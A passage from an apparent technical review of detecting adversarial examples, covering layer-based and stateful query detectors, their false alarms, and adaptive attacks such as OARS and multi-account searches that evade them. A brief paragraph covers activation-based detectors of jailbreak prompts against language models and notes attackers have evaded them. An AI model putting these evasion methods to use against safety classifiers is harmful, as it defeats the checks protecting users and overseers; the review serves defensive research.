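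*NeuroTrace* had a detection rate of 99.75% against PGD, compared with 90.1% for CIGA, an earlier graph detector. Part of that advantage may come from *NeuroTrace*'s training on adversarial examples, since CIGA uses one-class classifiers to look for anomalies. *NeuroTrace*'s graphs take a long time to build. One passage in the paper gives 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, but the measured averages are 16 to 21 seconds, and *NeuroTrace* recommends the method mainly for offline audits and investigations.

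*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a much smaller graph that measures agreement between layers more directly. Each node summarises a whole stage of the network as a short vector, and each edge's weight depends on the cosine similarity between the two vectors it connects. The edge weights therefore change with every input, whereas in *NeuroTrace* they come from the trained classifier.

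GraphRectify mainly addresses the concern that a detector built on one network's layers stops working when the owner replaces that network, because the new activations have different sizes and meanings. It keeps the trained graph detector and learns only how to convert the new network's activations into a form the detector can use. In all the reported tests, this gave a higher AUROC than training a new detector from scratch, although the new detector remained competitive when very little data was available.

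### Which honest inputs would look inconsistent?

These detectors make different assumptions about clean inputs, so they should also raise different false alarms.

| Detector | What it assumes about clean inputs | Clean input it might reject |
|---|---|---|
| Layer Regression | A small network can predict the late features from the early layers | An unusual view that the classifier handles but the small network doesn't |
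| Recovery Testing | The final activations contain enough information to reconstruct earlier ones | A cluttered scene whose details the final layer discards |
| Logit-layer Testing | The predicted class is confident and survives small changes | An image that could reasonably belong to two classes |
| Feature paths | The activations point towards the same class average at every layer | An untypical member of its class |
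| *NeuroTrace* | The graph looks more like clean training graphs than attacked ones | An input unlike either training group |

The studies don't test most of these predictions. Mumcu and Yilmaz, for instance, tested Layer Regression only on clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. For VGG19, an older image classifier, this left 4,257 of 10,000 ImageNet test images. The discarded images probably include many of the ambiguous and unusual ones most likely to cause false alarms.

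The layers can agree with one another even when the network misclassifies a clean image. If a husky resembles a wolf, its activations may be wolf-like from the middle layers to the end, and the image would pass a check for agreement. An image whose activations move back and forth between husky and wolf would be more likely to fail. Mumcu and Yilmaz give a similar example from speech recognition. The recogniser got half the words wrong in a clean clip and 40% wrong in an attacked one, but the clean clip's score was 0.13 and the attacked clip's was 1.6. This is only one pair of clips, but it suggests that Layer Regression doesn't simply detect mistakes.

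Like the detectors that compare activations with clean ones, these can raise false alarms when conditions change. If a camera's lens fogs up, the relationship between early and late activations may change even for images that the classifier still labels correctly, and small networks trained only on clear images may predict or reconstruct the activations badly. A defender could collect foggy images and use them to raise the threshold, but that would also let more adversarial examples through.

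## Can the search for an adversarial example be caught while it runs?

The detectors described so far examine finished inputs, one at a time or in groups. Many attackers have to send a classifier hundreds or thousands of altered copies of an image before they find an adversarial example. An online service can store the images its users send, and stateful detection compares each new image, or query, with the stored ones to try to stop the search before it succeeds. *AdvQDet* (2024), which presents one such detector, points out that most detectors of finished examples are designed for white-box attacks, so they can't detect these intermediate queries.

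### Why the search leaves a record

Without the network's weights, an attacker can't calculate the gradient and has to work out from the network's answers which changes help. NES, a common query-based attack, estimates the gradient as

∇L(x) ≈ (1/σn) Σᵢ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

where u₁ to uₙ are random directions and σ is a small distance. Directions in which the loss is higher count for more in the sum. The estimate is accurate only if σ is small, so the queries have to be close together. If the service returns only a label, NES must also estimate the loss at each point from the labels of images around it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, describe default settings of four directions and 50 images around each point, or 200 queries for a single step.

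Some attacks that don't estimate the gradient also move in small steps. The Boundary attack starts from an image of another class and gradually moves it towards the original, checking that the label stays wrong. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between consecutive queries in several attacks on ImageNet and found it was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two random photographs.

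An attacker who has the weights or uses a substitute network can run the whole search on a private computer, so the service receives only the finished example. Chen and colleagues suggest dealing separately with examples transferred from a substitute network, by training the classifier on adversarial examples made against several other networks. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of transferred FGSM examples from 73.8% to 14.4%, but the error rate on clean images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

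An attacker who will accept a mistake on any image hardly needs to search, because a classifier with 92% accuracy gets about one in 13 ordinary images wrong.

### Comparing queries from one account

Chen and colleagues' detector uses an encoder, a small network that turns each image into 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it, and different numbers to unrelated images. The service stores each account's encoded queries. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service bans the account and deletes its stored queries.

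The threshold would falsely flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a user sent them all in random order. Random photographs rarely resemble one another, so a user who uploads 60 pictures of the same dog, or a fixed camera that sends a frame every second, would be much more likely to trigger a ban.

Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on two attacks, using a service that returned only labels. The Boundary attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while NES needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, the fastest possible rate when the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. But both eventually succeeded on every image, so an attacker who kept opening new accounts would succeed too.

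The scheme therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. Chen and colleagues also designed attacks to hide the search from their detector. The most effective attack succeeded on 76% of images but needed 97 accounts on average.

### Comparing queries from every account

Blacklight compares each query with those from all accounts, because attackers can often create accounts cheaply. It rejects suspicious queries instead of banning the sender, so a false alarm does less harm to an honest user.

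Blacklight first rounds the pixel values in steps of 50, which removes many small changes. It then puts the values in one long row and moves a window along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a window of 20 has 3,053 positions. At each position, a hash function turns the contents of the window into a number that looks random and changes completely if any value in the window changes. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest numbers as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them also appear in an earlier fingerprint, the service rejects the query.

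If an attacker changes one value by enough to survive the rounding, at most 20 of the 3,053 windows change. On average, this changes less than one of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint. The hash also depends on a secret random value, so an attacker can't calculate fingerprints in advance. Blacklight clears its record periodically, for instance once a day, and then picks a new secret value.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It first flagged most attacks after an average of two to seven queries, and the Boundary attack after 19 to 48. The attacks that finished without a detector usually needed hundreds to tens of thousands of queries. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false positive rate on test images was below 0.1%, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*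 (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) later reported 0.2% on about a million small photographs.

On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged 69% of the Boundary attack's queries and at least 96% of the queries from each of the other attacks. Chen and colleagues' scheme flagged less than 2%, and between 78% and 100% of attackers who kept going succeeded against it. This comparison assumes that new accounts cost nothing. The older scheme can't flag more than about 2% of queries because it clears its record after each detection, and it relies on bans to stop the attacker.

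### Following a search through the activations

Neither of these schemes uses the activations of the classifier it protects. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2024) examines how the activations change during a search. For a network that classifies images of breast tissue as cancer or non-cancer, it measures how much each of the 770 neurons in the dense layers contributes to the output.

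Some neurons were much more active for one class than for the other. One took part in 73% of the predictions for non-cancer images but 20% of those for cancer images. As an attack changed a non-cancer image until the network labelled it as cancer, the neurons associated with non-cancer contributed less and those associated with cancer contributed more.

In one search of 100 steps, the detector raised an alarm at step 12, and Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues let the search continue to study the rest. The detector compared the stored images and didn't use the activations, which the researchers only visualised. They suggest building a detector that does use them, but they didn't test one. We also can't judge from a single search how early the alarm usually comes, or how often a series of harmless images would trigger it.

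Overall, the detector caught 99.5% of searches but none of the adversarial examples made beforehand. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and PGD, all of which need the network's gradient. An attacker who can compute the gradient has no reason to send the intermediate images to the service, so a real defender would probably never see these searches.

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, which matters a great deal because their system responds to an alarm by returning the opposite label. This is meant to make the attacker believe the search has succeeded and stop, but after a false alarm, a doctor could be told that a cancerous sample was healthy.

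### Attacks that adapt to the detector

Li and colleagues considered Blacklight extremely difficult to evade, because an attacker's queries would have to differ from one another while staying close to the original image. The perturbation budget limits how far the finished example can be from the original, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular encoder or fingerprint will treat every pair of queries in the search as similar.

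Feng and colleagues developed a set of adaptive query strategies called OARS and applied them to six existing attacks. They tested the modified attacks against Blacklight, a similar detector called PIHA, and a detector for malware classifiers. For every combination of detector and dataset, at least one of the six attacks succeeded on 99% or more of the inputs.

Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, OARS raised the success rate of the NES attack from 0% to 99%. The successful attacks took about 1,500 queries on average, compared with about 900 on an undefended network. At typical prices, the extra queries would cost less than a dollar. OARS helped some attacks less. On ImageNet, the Boundary attack with OARS succeeded against Blacklight on only 38% of images.

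Chen and colleagues' scheme was vulnerable even without OARS. Feng and colleagues succeeded on at least 98% of images by spreading ordinary attacks over an average of 2 to 21 accounts. This is far fewer than the 288 in the original test, mainly because newer attacks need fewer queries. Square, the attack that needed only two accounts, was also easier because it could cause any wrong label rather than a chosen one.

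A defender could make the detector stricter so that it also flags less similar queries. When Feng and colleagues tried this with Blacklight, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors, so better settings can only improve the trade-off between detection and false positives to a limited extent.

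### Using the order of the network's answers

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) adds a second source of evidence, the network's soft labels, or class probabilities. The scheme first groups similar queries, using a fingerprint like Blacklight's but with coarser rounding and more randomness. This first check is set to be strict and produces many false alarms, which the scheme then filters out using the soft labels. The defender always has these probabilities, even if the service shows users only the final label.

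An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the probability of the original class tends to change gradually over the search. Probabilities for similar but harmless images should vary without a pattern. Once a group contains 15 queries, the detector lists the probabilities in order and applies the Ljung–Box test, which calculates

Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ ρₖ² / (n − k)

where n is the number of queries and ρₖ is the correlation between probabilities k places apart. A large Q means that earlier values help to predict later ones. The detector flags the group if a Q this large would occur less than 2.5% of the time in a sequence with no such pattern. If the test used only neighbouring values, a group of 15 would need a correlation of about 0.53.

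Lee, Fang and Chang compared their scheme with Blacklight on five query-based attacks. They mixed the attack queries with ordinary photographs and stills from video cameras. The table gives average rates for their scheme, for Blacklight with its usual settings, and for Blacklight tuned for accuracy on these data.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-10 FPR | ImageNet TPR | ImageNet FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
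| Blacklight, usual settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase scheme | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight's false positive rate was much higher than in earlier tests because about 29% of the clean images were camera stills, many of them nearly identical. Most of its false alarms came from these stills. A detector based on similarity alone can therefore raise many false alarms when honest users send similar images.

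But the stills were in random order, which would remove any time pattern. In a separate test, Lee, Fang and Chang used successive stills, and their scheme flagged none of the 100 sequences for either dataset. That is stronger evidence, but a moving camera could still cause false alarms. As a car approaches a stop sign, the probability of "stop sign" may rise steadily from frame to frame, much as a probability changes during an attack.

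The second check also takes time. The scheme needed about 20 queries on average to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, and it can't flag a group with fewer than 15 queries. Some searches finish sooner. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the ordinary Square attack got past PIHA on 29% of CIFAR-10 images, after an average of three queries.

Lee, Fang and Chang claim that OARS can defeat their scheme only by adding so much noise that the attack loses its purpose. Their evidence is limited to OARS versions of two attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, tested on 20 images from each dataset and only against the first check. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but a true success rate of up to about 14% would be compatible with no successes on 20 images.

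Lee, Fang and Chang's OARS attacks also failed against Blacklight on every CIFAR-10 image, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% for HopSkipJump and 98% for Boundary. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence for the new scheme, since the same attacks couldn't defeat a detector already known to be vulnerable. The ImageNet result is more informative, because there the attacks succeeded against Blacklight on 35% and 55% of images. Lee, Fang and Chang didn't test NES, which had been the most successful attack against Blacklight on both datasets in Feng and colleagues' tests.

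The claim about noise is also weaker than it sounds. Getting queries past the first check took about twice as much noise as it did with Blacklight. For HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, the noise went up to about 14, apparently in pixel-value steps out of 255, which is within the range Kurakin and colleagues described as slight noise. This noise is also in the queries, where more of it should make the search less accurate, but the finished example doesn't have to contain it.

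No one besides Lee, Fang and Chang appears to have published a test of their claim, and they didn't test an attack designed to hide the time pattern from the second check.

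## How does detection accuracy vary with the attack, the network and the data?

Published AUROCs for layer-based detectors range from no better than guessing to almost 100%, sometimes for the same detector. Most come from tests with detector-unaware attacks, so they measure how well a detector detects attacks that aren't designed to evade it.

### Five attacks on one network

Yun and colleagues compared their scores with several older detectors on a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. One of these detectors, BEYOND, makes altered copies of an image and passes the image and its copies through a second, much larger network trained on unlabelled images. It rejects the image if that network's results for the image don't agree with those for the copies.

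The table gives AUROCs. LID is the only method in the table that needs adversarial examples for training, so it has two columns, one for attacks it trained on and one for other attacks.

| Attack | LID, attack seen | LID, attack unseen | BEYOND | Recovery Testing | Logit-layer Testing | Combined score (RLT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 73.6% | 71.1% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| PGD | 68.0% | 61.3% | 99.3% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
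| CW | 55.7% | – | 99.2% | 99.99% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| AutoAttack | 56.3% | 55.6% | 99.2% | 99.99% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Square | 85.9% | 66.2% | 99.3% | 85.4% | 97.5% | 96.0% |

The hardest attack to detect varies by detector. Square is the hardest for Recovery Testing but the easiest for LID when LID has trained on it. Yun and colleagues also tested an older detector by Hu and colleagues. Its AUROC was 95.8% against Square and 53.6% against AutoAttack, nearly the reverse of Recovery Testing's results.

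Recovery Testing's drop from 99.99% on AutoAttack to 85.4% on Square is larger than it looks. If its scores for clean and adversarial examples follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch practically every AutoAttack example at an FPR of 5%, but only about 44% of the Square ones. Yun and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that PGD and Square barely disturb the intermediate layers and mainly affect the logits, which Recovery Testing can't check. Logit-layer Testing does better against both attacks.

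Square's stopping point may also matter. The attack normally stops once the label changes, so its examples tend to lie near a boundary between classes. Their final activations may still be close to those of the clean image, which would make the reconstruction errors small. Logit-layer Testing should do well on such examples, because a slight change to the image can easily change the label again. Stopping near the boundary can't explain the weaker result for PGD, which continues past it.

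Recovery Testing is nearly perfect against AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack includes Square. AutoAttack usually runs its four attacks in sequence, and each one receives only the images on which the earlier ones failed to fool the classifier. On a network with no special training against attacks, the first attack, a version of PGD, succeeds on almost every image, so very few reach Square. A detector's result against AutoAttack on such a network is therefore mostly a result against one gradient attack.

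Yun and colleagues' ImageNet results, from the 121-layer network DenseNet-121, don't fit their explanation. Here Recovery Testing did best against PGD (99.99%) and worse against FGSM (94.3%) and CW (92.2%), although the budgets for FGSM and PGD were the same as before. If PGD mainly affected the logits in general, Recovery Testing should have detected it less well here too. Which layers an attack disturbs probably depends on the network or the images, but the experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which.

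Combining the Recovery Testing and Logit-layer Testing scores usually improved detection. But against CW on ImageNet, the combined score had an AUROC of 91.2%, lower than either score alone. Against Square on CIFAR-10, it did worse than Logit-layer Testing alone because Recovery Testing added mostly noise.

Yun and colleagues' results for LID are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Ma and colleagues reported an AUROC of 98.9% against CW on CIFAR-10, while Yun and colleagues report 55.7% for the same detector, dataset and type of attack, even with CW examples in the training set. The two tests used different networks, and may also have used different attack settings and implementations of LID. The 43-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between methods, so a detector's rank in a single comparison is weak evidence of how good it is.

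### Attacks that were missing from training

Detectors that learn from adversarial examples can lose much of their accuracy on a new attack. On ImageNet, LID's AUROC against PGD was 98.1% when its training set included PGD and 52.6% when it didn't. Under the same bell-curve assumption, at an FPR of 5%, LID would catch about 90% of adversarial examples in the first case and 6% in the second. Its AUROC against FGSM fell less, from 99.2% to 90.3%.

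A detector called LNG shows a similar pattern. It connects each input to nearby reference examples in a graph and classifies the graph. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 91.4% to 63.1% against PGD and from 84.0% to 58.5% against AutoAttack, but only from 99.9% to 98.5% against FGSM. FGSM's large, crude changes seem easy to detect whatever the training attack was.

The PGD result for LID may overstate how much accuracy falls just because an attack is new. CW is the only attack missing from Yun and colleagues' results for unseen attacks, which suggests that the detectors were trained on CW for those tests. On ImageNet, LID reached only 58.8% against CW even after training on it, so it had apparently learned very little from CW that it could apply to PGD. Training on a different attack might have transferred much better.

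Detectors that train only on clean images have the same AUROC whether or not an attack counts as "seen", but researchers may still tune their settings on particular attacks. For DeiT on CIFAR-100, Mumcu and Yilmaz chose the layers that did best in a preliminary trial of Layer Regression against PGD and PIF. Their main results for those two attacks are the same as in the trial, so they may be too favourable.

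*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a useful comparison because its detector doesn't read the network's layers. It describes each image by 51 numbers, most of which measure fine detail and the strength and direction of edges. A small classifier uses these numbers to label the image clean or adversarial. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images.

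FeatureLens was 97.8% to 99.75% accurate on the attack it had trained on and 86.2% to 99.6% accurate on the others. Its highest error rate on a new attack (13.8%) was about six times its highest on the training attack (2.2%). These figures are accuracies, so they can't be ranked against the AUROCs of LID or Recovery Testing. But they show that different attacks leave similar traces in the pixels. A layer-based detector that catches an unseen attack may therefore be responding to traces that a much simpler detector could find in the image.

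### Seven attacks from one family

In 2024, Mumcu and Yilmaz reported an average AUROC of 97.6% for Layer Regression across 84 combinations of seven attacks, six networks and two sets of images. The next-best method, VLAD, averaged 82.9% across the same combinations. It compares the classifier's output with that of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text.

The seven attacks were less varied than one might expect. All are iterative gradient attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value. BIM, PGD and APGD (a version of PGD from AutoAttack) follow the gradient over many steps. VMI and VNI also use information about how the gradient varied in earlier steps. PIF spreads its changes over patches of pixels, and ANDA tries to make examples that also fool other networks. The comparison included no single-step, minimum-perturbation or query-based attacks.

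This choice of attacks probably made some of the rival methods look worse than they are. One of them, feature squeezing, reduces the number of colours in an image or smooths it, then checks how much the classifier's output changes. Its AUROC against BIM on VGG19 with CIFAR-100 was 0.6%, which means it separated adversarial examples from clean images almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. This happened because the adversarial examples were more stable than the clean images, as with the older detector that had an AUROC of 2.65% against BIM. Examples close to a boundary, such as those from DeepFool, should be much less stable, so feature squeezing might do well on them.

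Five of the seven rival methods were designed to clean the image, for instance by compressing it as a JPEG, rather than to detect adversarial examples. Mumcu and Yilmaz turned them into detectors by checking whether the cleaning changed the predicted label.

In the extended tests in the 2025 version of the paper, Layer Regression had AUROCs of 96% to 99% against AutoAttack on the six networks. On ResNet-50 and ViT, a transformer, it reached 98% to 99% against attacks that aim for a particular wrong label and 95% to 96% against attacks with an L2 budget. These attacks are all mainly gradient attacks, for the reason given above for AutoAttack.

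The 2025 version also compares Layer Regression with a stronger competing detector, EPS-AD, the slow one that uses an image-generating model. On 1,000 images and three networks, both had an average AUROC of 99%, so Layer Regression's advantage over EPS-AD is speed. Mumcu and Yilmaz moved VLAD into this smaller comparison because it takes so much computation. The best of the other methods left in the larger comparison averaged only 64%, so Layer Regression's reported lead over the next-best method grew from 15 points to 34 without any improvement in the detector.

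### Budgets, failed attacks and averages

Comparisons between attacks often vary the size of the perturbation along with the search method. For example, Yun and colleagues allowed FGSM a maximum perturbation two and a half times as large as PGD's, which could explain part of the difference between the two attacks' CIFAR-10 results.

The budget's effect also depends on the detector and on the range tested. In 2024, Mumcu and Yilmaz found that the AUROC of Layer Regression rose with the budget, with a slight dip at the smallest budget, 0.01 (about 2.5 steps). The 2025 version reports the same performance at every budget for PGD on ViT, but its smallest budget is 4 steps. EPS-AD did considerably worse at 4 steps than at larger budgets. A claim that the budget doesn't matter may therefore hold only for large enough perturbations.

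A second difficulty is that Mumcu and Yilmaz count only the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. As explained earlier, this is a sensible way to measure a detector, but the detector is then tested on a different set of images for each attack. A strong attack succeeds on nearly all images, while a weak one succeeds mainly on those that were already close to a decision boundary.

It also doesn't show how much damage each attack would do. Suppose attack A fools the classifier on 95% of images and the detector catches 95% of those, while attack B fools it on 20% and the detector catches only 80% of those. A then gets past both the classifier and the detector on 4.75% of all attempts, and B on 4%, even though the detector is worse at catching B. Comparing the two attacks therefore requires their success rates as well as the AUROCs.

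Averages cause a third problem because they hide a detector's worst results, and an attacker can choose the attack that produces them. Layer Regression's AUROC averages 97.6% but is 84.6% against ANDA on ViT with CIFAR-100. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with the average AUROC would catch about 88% of adversarial examples at an FPR of 5%, while one with the lower AUROC would catch about 42%. Averaging also hides differences between methods. Over the five CIFAR-10 attacks in Yun and colleagues' comparison, BEYOND averages 99.2% and the combined score 99.0%, but their worst results are 98.9% and 96.0%.

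Granese, Picot and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in *MEAD* (2022). They attack each image in several ways and count a success only if the detector recognises every version. Detectors that had looked strong against single attacks did poorly on this measure.

Even the lowest AUROC for any one attack can't replace such a test. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the examples from each of five attacks. If it always misses the same images, it catches all five versions of 95% of images. If its misses are independent, it catches all five versions of only 77%, and an attacker who sends all five will get at least one through for the other 23%. The results for each attack separately are the same in both cases.

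### Changing the network

Detection accuracy can depend as much on the network as on the attack. The table shows the average AUROC that Mumcu and Yilmaz reported in 2024 for Layer Regression over the same seven attacks.

| Network | Type | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Convolutional | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Inception v3 | Convolutional | 96.5% | 100.0% |
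| ViT | Transformer | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| DeiT | Transformer | 99.6% | 92.5% |
| LeViT | Transformer | 98.1% | 97.0% |

Layer Regression's AUROC was higher on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet for all three convolutional networks and lower for all three transformers. DeiT had the best result on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-100. The choice of layers may matter more than the type of network or the size of the images. Changing the layers for DeiT on CIFAR-100 changed the AUROC by 12 points against PGD and 23 against PIF, more than the gap between any two networks in the table.

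All of these tests used a new detector for each network. GraphRectify instead adapts an existing detector to a new network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it on three changes of network: from an 18-layer residual network to a 34-layer one, the reverse, and from the 18-layer network to MobileNetV2, a smaller network with a different design. They used images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a set of somewhat larger photographs.

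The attacks in GraphRectify's tests all took the detector into account, so these AUROCs can't be compared with those above, only with one another. Without adaptation, the old detector had an average AUROC of 29.9% on the new networks. GraphRectify's adaptation raised this to 87.7%, while a detector trained from scratch on the new network reached 84.0%.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute the 29.9% to a mismatch between the two networks' activations. The attacks probably contributed too, because they lower the detector score of each adversarial example but don't change the clean images. Even a detector with meaningless scores would then rank adversarial examples below clean ones. The old detector might have been closer to guessing against an attack that didn't take it into account.

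How much the adaptation helps depends on the amount of data for the new network. With 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better on average (78.9% against 76.4% for GraphRectify), but GraphRectify did better with 5% or more. Its gain was largest for the change to MobileNetV2, where it reached 85.0% and the detector trained from scratch reached 78.1%.

The reused detector may not explain GraphRectify's advantage over a detector trained from scratch. GraphRectify also runs the old classifier on every input and uses its activations to correct those of the new one. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the old classifier's activations with zeros, the AUROC fell to 81.9%, slightly below that of the detector trained from scratch. So the advantage may come from running each image through two networks. A fairer comparison would give the newly trained detector access to both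 networks too. Running the old classifier also takes extra computation on every input, which reduces the benefit of not training a new detector.

### Models that combine images and text

Vision-language models turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and are trained to place an image close to its caption. Such a model can classify an image without training on the classes, by finding which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", is closest to it. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied four familiar measures to these models: LID, the Mahalanobis distance, the average distance to the ten nearest clean embeddings (k-NN), and a kernel density estimate (KDE), which measures how crowded the space around an input is.

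CLIP processes images and text separately. On a convolutional version of it, the k-NN distance had AUROCs of at least 99.6% for five image datasets at an attack budget of 8/255. The AUROCs were similar whether the attack changed only the image or also one word of the text.

The results varied much more for ALBEF, which has an additional network that combines the image and text embeddings. The next table gives AUROCs for an attack on ALBEF's combined embedding.

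| Images | Number of classes | k-NN | LID | KDE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 76.0% | 96.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 86.5% | 92.3% | 87.6% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 66.8% | 81.4% |

The network and the attack are the same in every row, but the k-NN distance ranges from nearly perfect to nearly useless as a detector. The size of the original images fits this pattern better than the number of classes, which can't be the main reason because STL-10 has only ten classes and gives worse results than CIFAR-100. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and have to be enlarged for a model like ALBEF, which blurs them. If the attack then adds fine detail to the enlarged image, no clean image in the set has similar detail. That would make the CIFAR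 results similar to the old MNIST ones, where the trace depended on a black border.

With an AUROC of 79%, the LID detector would have to reject 68% of clean images to catch 95% of the adversarial ImageNet examples.

Detection accuracy also depends on which layers the detector uses. The k-NN, KDE and Mahalanobis measures use the output of the image network, before ALBEF combines it with the text. An attack on the combined embedding doesn't need to move the image embedding far from normal. The LID detector also uses the layers where the two are combined, which may be why it did better than k-NN in every row.

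The effect was even stronger for TCL, a similar model, when matching photographs with captions. The k-NN distance had AUROCs of 32.9% and 33.9% on two datasets, so in about two-thirds of pairs, the adversarial image was closer to its clean neighbours than the clean image was to its own. LID had an AUROC of about 84% on both datasets.

To support GeoDetect, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove that an adversarial embedding is, on average, further from a random clean embedding than the original was. But the proof assumes that clean embeddings lie close to some surface and that adversarial ones lie more than three times as far from it as any clean one, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The TCL results suggest that this assumption can fail when an attack aims at a later part of the model, although the k-NN distance isn't exactly the quantity in the theorem, since it uses only the nearest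 neighbours.

The tests also favour the detector because the LID classifier is always trained on examples of the same attack it is tested on. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues mix clean and adversarial examples, then use 80% to set thresholds or train the classifier and the remaining 20% for testing. These figures therefore don't show how well the classifier would detect a new attack.

### Traffic signs, video, speech and prompts

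Layer Regression has also had some success with traffic signs. Mumcu and Yilmaz report AUROCs of 97% against FGSM, 99% against PGD, 95% against an attack that alters a patch of the image and 94% against one that imitates natural light falling on the sign. This was a small test on one network, but its attacks were more varied than the seven in the main experiment. The last two don't rely on faint changes spread over the whole image, and the AUROC was only slightly lower for them.

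Detection accuracy also depended on the attack when the classifier had to recognise actions in video. Against a version of PGD, Layer Regression had AUROCs of 99% on one network and 95% on another. Against an attack that makes the video's colours flicker, it had 89% and 92%. VLAD, which was originally designed for video, did better in one of the four cases and was about two points behind on average, a much smaller gap than on CIFAR-100.

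The speech test used 500 clips and a recogniser called Wav2vec. Layer Regression had an AUROC of 99%, but the only attack tested was FGSM, which takes a single step. The result is little evidence of how well Layer Regression would detect a more refined attack on speech.

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. The attacker writes a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and a small classifier tries to detect such prompts from the hidden-layer activations. Text has no natural equivalent of a perturbation budget, since the attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, so it is harder to measure how much a new attack differs from those in the training set. A fair test also needs clean prompts on the same subjects as the adversarial ones. If the adversarial prompts are all about weapons and the clean ones about cooking, a classifier can separate them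 perfectly by topic and then flag a harmless question about the history of weapons. Attackers have evaded these detectors too.

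## Why have attackers who know the detector kept defeating it?

A detector-unaware attack has to meet one condition, which is a wrong label. A detector adds another, because its score also has to stay at or below the threshold. An adaptive attacker therefore looks for a perturbation δ with

f(x + δ) ≠ y, s(x + δ) ≤ τ and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f gives the classifier's label, s is the detector score and τ is the threshold. A search can't follow the slope of a yes-or-no condition, so researchers usually combine the first two into one quantity:

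maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ·s(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In this joint objective, L is the classifier's loss, as before, and λ sets how much a low detector score counts compared with a high loss.

An attacker can usually find a change to an image that both fools the classifier and evades the detector. A small step can raise the classifier's loss and lower the detector's score at the same time, unless the directions that do each fastest are exactly opposed. This is very unlikely for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values to adjust. A detector is safe only if its score exceeds the threshold for every perturbation within the budget that changes the label. A score that merely tends to be high for adversarial examples is not enough.

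Training a detector on past attacks doesn't give it this property, because it learns a boundary between clean inputs and the examples those attacks produced. An attacker using the joint objective can find misclassified inputs on the clean side of that boundary. The training set contained few such inputs because earlier attacks weren't designed to find them. If the defender retrains on the new examples, the boundary moves and the attacker can search again.

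### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors from seven papers. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know about the detector, one who has its weights, and one who knows its design and training method but not its weights. They used the CW attack and always aimed for a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing just any mistake. Because CW minimises the perturbation, they judged each detector mainly by how much larger the average perturbation had to be to evade it.

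Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their authors had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against an attacker who had the weights, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Three of the ten detectors used the network's inner layers. One of them, by Metzen and colleagues, was a second network that detected 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA in Carlini and Wagner's tests. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train against CW caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. For the adaptive attack, they treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class and combined the classifier and detector into one network, which they attacked in the usual way. The average L2 perturbation rose from 0.169 to 0.227, still far too small to see.

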